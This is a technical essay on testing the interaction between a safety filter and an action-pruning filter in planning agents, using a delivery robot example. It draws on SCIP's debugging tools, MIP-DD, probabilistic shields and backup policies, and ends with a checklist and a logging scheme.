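The simplest test is to generate many small problems and solve each one exactly, twice, under the safety requirement, once with the full list of actions and once with only the actions the speed filter keeps. Both runs should give the same result for whether a safe policy exists and, if one does, the same safe optimum.

The delivery robot example shows why the test should compare both whether a safe policy exists and what it returns. If the speed filter removes only *ramp*, a safe policy still exists but is worth 1 instead of 6, so a test that checked only existence would pass. A test that compared only returns could miss an empty list if the code scores it as 0 and the safe optimum is also 0. The engineer should also compare the runs from every viable state, because if the filter removes only *back out*, the difference appears only at s1.

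A computer can test every problem of a very small size, such as two states with two actions each. Each action leads to one of the two states or ends the episode, has a reward of 0, 1 or 2, and is either safe or unsafe. That makes 18 versions of each action and 18⁴ = 104,976 problems. They include a version of the corridor and the ramp in which the ramp ends the episode immediately. They also include many ties, which can cause replacement loops and would almost never occur with random decimal rewards.

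For larger problems, the engineer has to test a random sample. An unsafe action should earn the most reward in many of these problems, because otherwise the filters will rarely conflict and the test will pass without checking much. Under a cost budget, the best policy may randomise, so the exact solution has to come from the linear program. Fallback code should be off during these tests because it would hide empty action lists.

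### Planting a safe trajectory

Large problems may have no exact solution to compare with, but the engineer often knows one safe way to do the task, for example from a human operator. The engineer can plant this trajectory in the problem and record which filter first removes one of its actions. If transitions are random, the engineer plants a policy instead and checks its actions in every state the policy can reach.

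Solver developers call this a debug solution. SCIP's documentation recommends it when the code cuts off a feasible solution and it's unclear which component did it. SCIP's *Debug Solution* explains that the developer supplies a solution and switches the mechanism on, and the solver then traces what excluded that solution. The error message in SCIP's source code gives the node of the search tree, its depth and the inference that cut the solution off.

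If the engineer plants "ramp, drive" for the delivery robot, the log will show that the speed filter removed *ramp* at s0 because *corridor* had a value of 10. No safe policy earns 10, so the engineer can trace the mistake to that value.

But a filter can also remove the planted trajectory legitimately. Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024), in *MIP-DD*, point out that strong dual reductions and symmetry rules can do this to an optimal debug solution. Suppose the robot has two equally good ramps and the engineer plants the left one. A correct filter that keeps only the right one will set off a false alarm. Whether a removal is an error depends on what the filter promises:

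| Promise | Removes a suboptimal safe policy | Removes an optimal safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| All-safe | error | error |
| All-optimal | allowed | error |
| One-optimal | allowed | allowed if another optimal safe policy remains |

If the filter records a replacement for each removal, the test can swap the planted trajectory for its replacement, check that the new trajectory is safe and earns at least as much, and continue from there. An unsafe replacement, a lower return or a loop is a real error. For example, the test fails when "ramp, drive" is replaced by "corridor, push", which is unsafe, but passes when the left ramp is replaced by the right ramp.

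Without recorded replacements, the engineer can still check the final answer. If a planted safe policy is worth 6, the safe optimum is at least 6. If an exact planner then returns a lower optimum, or no safe policy, there is an error, whether or not the planted policy survived. Hoen and colleagues use the equivalent check in their debugging tool because legitimate removals of optimal solutions can't trigger it. The check doesn't locate the error, and it misses errors that don't lower the optimum below the planted policy's value. For example, planting "corridor, back out", which is worth 1, would not expose a filter that lowers the safe optimum from 6 to 1.

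### Shrinking a failing case

A failure in a real system may involve thousands of states, most of them irrelevant. Delta debugging removes the irrelevant parts automatically. The tool makes a small simplification and runs the program again. It keeps the simplification if the failure still occurs and undoes it otherwise.

MIP-DD does this for integer programming solvers. It deletes constraints, fixes variables at their values in a known feasible solution, simplifies the objective, rounds numbers and changes solver settings. It can also test changes in batches. With 100,000 constraints and a limit of 100 solver runs, it tries to delete 1,000 constraints at a time. Its early versions contributed to 24 of the 51 documented fixes for integer programming bugs in SCIP versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1.

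In one case, SCIP reported a solution with an objective value of 23,706 as optimal when the true minimum was 11,460. MIP-DD took 48 minutes and 69,430 solver runs to reduce the problem from 3,117 variables and 1,293 constraints to seven variables and four constraints. It also switched off most of the solver's features, which left two routines as the likely cause of the error.

One of these routines takes a point, rounds its cost up to a whole number and excludes every solution that costs less. This is valid only if no feasible solution costs less than the point, which is true of the points it normally receives. The other routine passed it a different kind of point, with a cost of about 11,646, so the first routine excluded the optimum at 11,460. The robot's filters fail for a similar reason, since each relies on something the other doesn't preserve.

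Another bug had been in SCIP's backlog for more than three years. The solver gave a wrong answer only with aggressive presolve settings. MIP-DD reset all but one of these settings to their defaults, and the remaining setting identified the faulty presolve routine. Hoen and colleagues think a debug solution would probably not have found this bug, because the routine applies dual reductions.

A similar tool for an agent would make one change at a time, deleting a state or action, rounding a reward or switching off a filter, and then recompute the remaining filters. It needs a precise definition of failure, such as "the full list contains a safe policy and the filtered list doesn't". If the definition were only "no action is left", the tool could delete every safe action itself and report a small but useless example. Keeping a planted safe policy intact throughout prevents this.

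The planted policy must actually be safe. Hoen and colleagues give an example in which a solver should maximise x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, where each variable is 0 or 1. If the developer mistakenly supplies (1, 1) as a feasible solution, the tool may fix x₂ at 1 and then report x₁ = 0 as a bug, even though it is now the correct answer. A planted trajectory that slightly exceeds a speed limit could mislead an engineer in the same way.

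### Measuring the filters together

The engineer can find out how often the filters conflict in ordinary use by running the agent from the same starting states without filters, with each filter alone, and with both. The delivery robot gets stuck only when both filters are on, so testing each filter separately would not reveal the problem.

Zhong and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in August 2026 for a safety filter and a learned ranking of candidate movements. Each version completed 600 simulated episodes.

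| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Candidates rejected | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, unchecked | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety filter only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Safety filter, random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 15% | 12% |
| Best candidate in hindsight | 74% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 8% |

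Collision rates alone would be misleading. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass the safety filter causes fewer collisions than ranking without it, but the robot succeeds in only 31% of episodes. The safety filter on its own cut collisions from 18% to 4% and raised the share of stuck episodes from 12% to 17%. Adding the ranking lowered that share to 9%.

The combination succeeded significantly more often than the safety filter alone (p ≈ 0.014), but its three-point lead over the ranking alone could be chance (p ≈ 0.29). Its advantage over the ranking alone is clearer for collisions, which fell from 9% to 3% over 600 episodes, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Zhong and colleagues suggest pairing episodes by starting state and random seed to detect smaller differences.

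All of these versions depend on a shortlist of candidates, so the study doesn't measure how much the shortlist reduces performance. Even with hindsight, the best choice from the shortlist succeeded in only 74% of episodes. An engineer could measure a speed filter's effect by adding a version that runs the safety filter on a much fuller list. If no action passes the safety filter in 8% of decisions with the shortlist and 1% with the fuller list, the speed filter is responsible for the 7-point difference.

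### What an empty list proves

If a planner finds a safe policy on a pruned list, that policy also exists on the full list. If it shows that the pruned list allows no safe policy, the full list may still allow one, unless the pruning provably keeps at least one safe policy whenever any exists. Any of the three promises, including one-optimal, is enough to guarantee this.

An empty action list in a later state proves that the state has no safe action only if the speed filter is guaranteed to keep a safe action in every viable state. The joint test gives such a guarantee.

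A false result can also spread to earlier states. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) work backwards from empty states in deterministic problems, much as a shield works backwards from forbidden ones. On the robot's pruned list, s1 is empty first and s0 follows. Someone who looks only at s0 will see that its one action leads to a dead end, which is a reasonable explanation. The software should therefore record the order in which states became empty, so the engineer can start with s1.

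A full list can also give a false result if the model is too uncertain. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024), a shield for a simulated satellite had to keep it safe for the next two time steps. With this shield, all 1,000 simulated satellites survived ten orbits under a random policy. When the shield had to keep the satellite safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian think the likely cause is that their description of the satellite's state leaves out the direction in which its reaction wheels spin.

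Software should therefore distinguish "no safe action found on the pruned list" from "no safe action found on the full list", and report "no safe action exists" only when this has been proved.

### Keeping the safest remaining action

During operation, the agent has to act even if nobody yet knows why its list of allowed actions is empty. Reed and Lahijanian's shield normally removes an action if its worst-case probability of a safety violation reaches a fixed threshold (5% in their experiments). If every action reaches the threshold, the shield keeps the one with the lowest probability. This needs almost no extra computation, but the remaining action may still be dangerous. The algorithm therefore also returns a worst-case probability of a violation for each state, which shows where the risk isn't kept below the threshold.

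Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid empty lists by making the threshold relative. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 they all do. The safest action always passes, so the shield never creates a dead end. The cost is that there is no fixed limit on risk. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, the shield allows it.

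A speed filter can undermine both methods by removing the safest actions before either method is applied. The table shows a fixed threshold of 5% and a relative threshold with δ = 0.5, which allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk.

| Action | Risk | Fixed, full list | Relative, full list | Fixed, pruned list | Relative, pruned list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 1% | allowed | allowed | deleted | deleted |
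| steer away | 4% | allowed | blocked | deleted | deleted |
| coast | 30% | blocked | blocked | kept as safest | allowed |
| accelerate | 50% | blocked | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Deleting *brake* and *steer away* raises the relative limit from 2% to 60%. The shield now allows *accelerate*, and no list is empty, so nothing alerts the engineer. To prevent this, the software should compute the lowest risk from the full list of actions. The limit then stays at 2%, both remaining actions exceed it, and the software can restore *brake*.

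Pruning after the shield has run can also make the shield's risk estimates wrong. Jansen and colleagues calculate an action's risk assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. For example, *Corridor* has a low risk only if the robot can back out, and pruning might remove that option.

An agent can have an action available and still do badly. In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, the shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because the ghosts could still surround it.

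### Restoring actions and keeping a backup

When the list is empty, the software can instead undo the speed filter's removals in the current state and run the safety filter again. If the safety filter recognises every safe action and the state is viable, this will find one. At s1 it restores *back out*, and the robot collects 1, though it's too late to collect 6. If the agent has already entered a state that isn't viable, restoring actions won't help.

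This takes time, and the agent may have little to spare. On Zhong and colleagues' robot computer, a full decision with 16 candidates took a median of 590 milliseconds. Most of that was spent on the learned ranking, and the safety check took only 14 milliseconds. In an emergency, the software can skip the ranking and take the first action that passes the safety check.

This method fails if the software runs the speed filter again on the restored list, because the filter will delete the same actions. Drawing more candidates from the same source has a similar weakness, as Bolla's experiment with another 64 samples showed. Under a cost budget, restoring actions also doesn't recover what the agent has already spent.

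A verified backup policy needs no search. Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre of Zhong and colleagues' robot in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. If no candidate passes the safety filter, the robot tries these steps in order:

1. It brakes.
2. It reverses to the last state in which it had an admissible action.
3. It draws more candidates, with a shorter horizon and more variety.
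4. It asks a human to take over.

The second step can cause a loop. If the robot returns to the earlier state and ranks the same action first, it will end up in the same place again. The software should block that action until something has changed.

The backup guarantees safety only against hazards included in the model. Zhong and colleagues exclude unexpected payloads and sensor blind spots, for example. Collisions still occurred in 3% of episodes with the full system. Engineers also have to verify the backup again for each type of robot, and a robot that keeps braking makes little progress on its task.

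A speed filter can't remove a backup on a protected list, but the list has to include every step of the manoeuvre. If braking takes three steps and the software protects only the first, the speed filter may delete the second.

I would restore actions first if there is time, and otherwise use the backup. Keeping the safest remaining action is a last resort for systems without a verified backup.

### Checklist and log

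Before deployment, the engineer should:

- solve small problems with and without the speed filter, including problems with ties and profitable unsafe actions;
- plant the best known safe policy in large problems;
- shrink each failure and add the result to the regular tests, as SCIP's developers do;
- run the agent with neither filter, each filter alone and both;
- compute relative risk limits on the full list;
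- run the backup from start to finish with the speed filter on.

For each decision, the log should contain:

- the list of actions before any filter has run;
- the number of actions left after each filter;
- the filter and version behind each removal, with the values or risks it used;
- the replacement for each action that the speed filter removed, and the plan behind the replacement's value;
- the lowest risk on the full list and on the pruned list;
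- any fallback used, and whether the full list contained a safe action.

It is easy to record the list of candidate actions too late, after a filter has run. Zhong and colleagues' control loop logs the candidates at every step, but as written it does so after a quick preliminary check has shortened the list, so the discarded candidates are not logged.

Logging the plan behind each value lets a program find conflicts automatically. At s1, the log would show the conflict over *push* directly. At s0, it would show that the speed filter removed *ramp* in favour of *corridor*, which the safety filter allows. This removal also depends on a forbidden action, but that is visible only in the plan "corridor, push". The program can search the log for such plans and raise an alarm before the robot enters the corridor.
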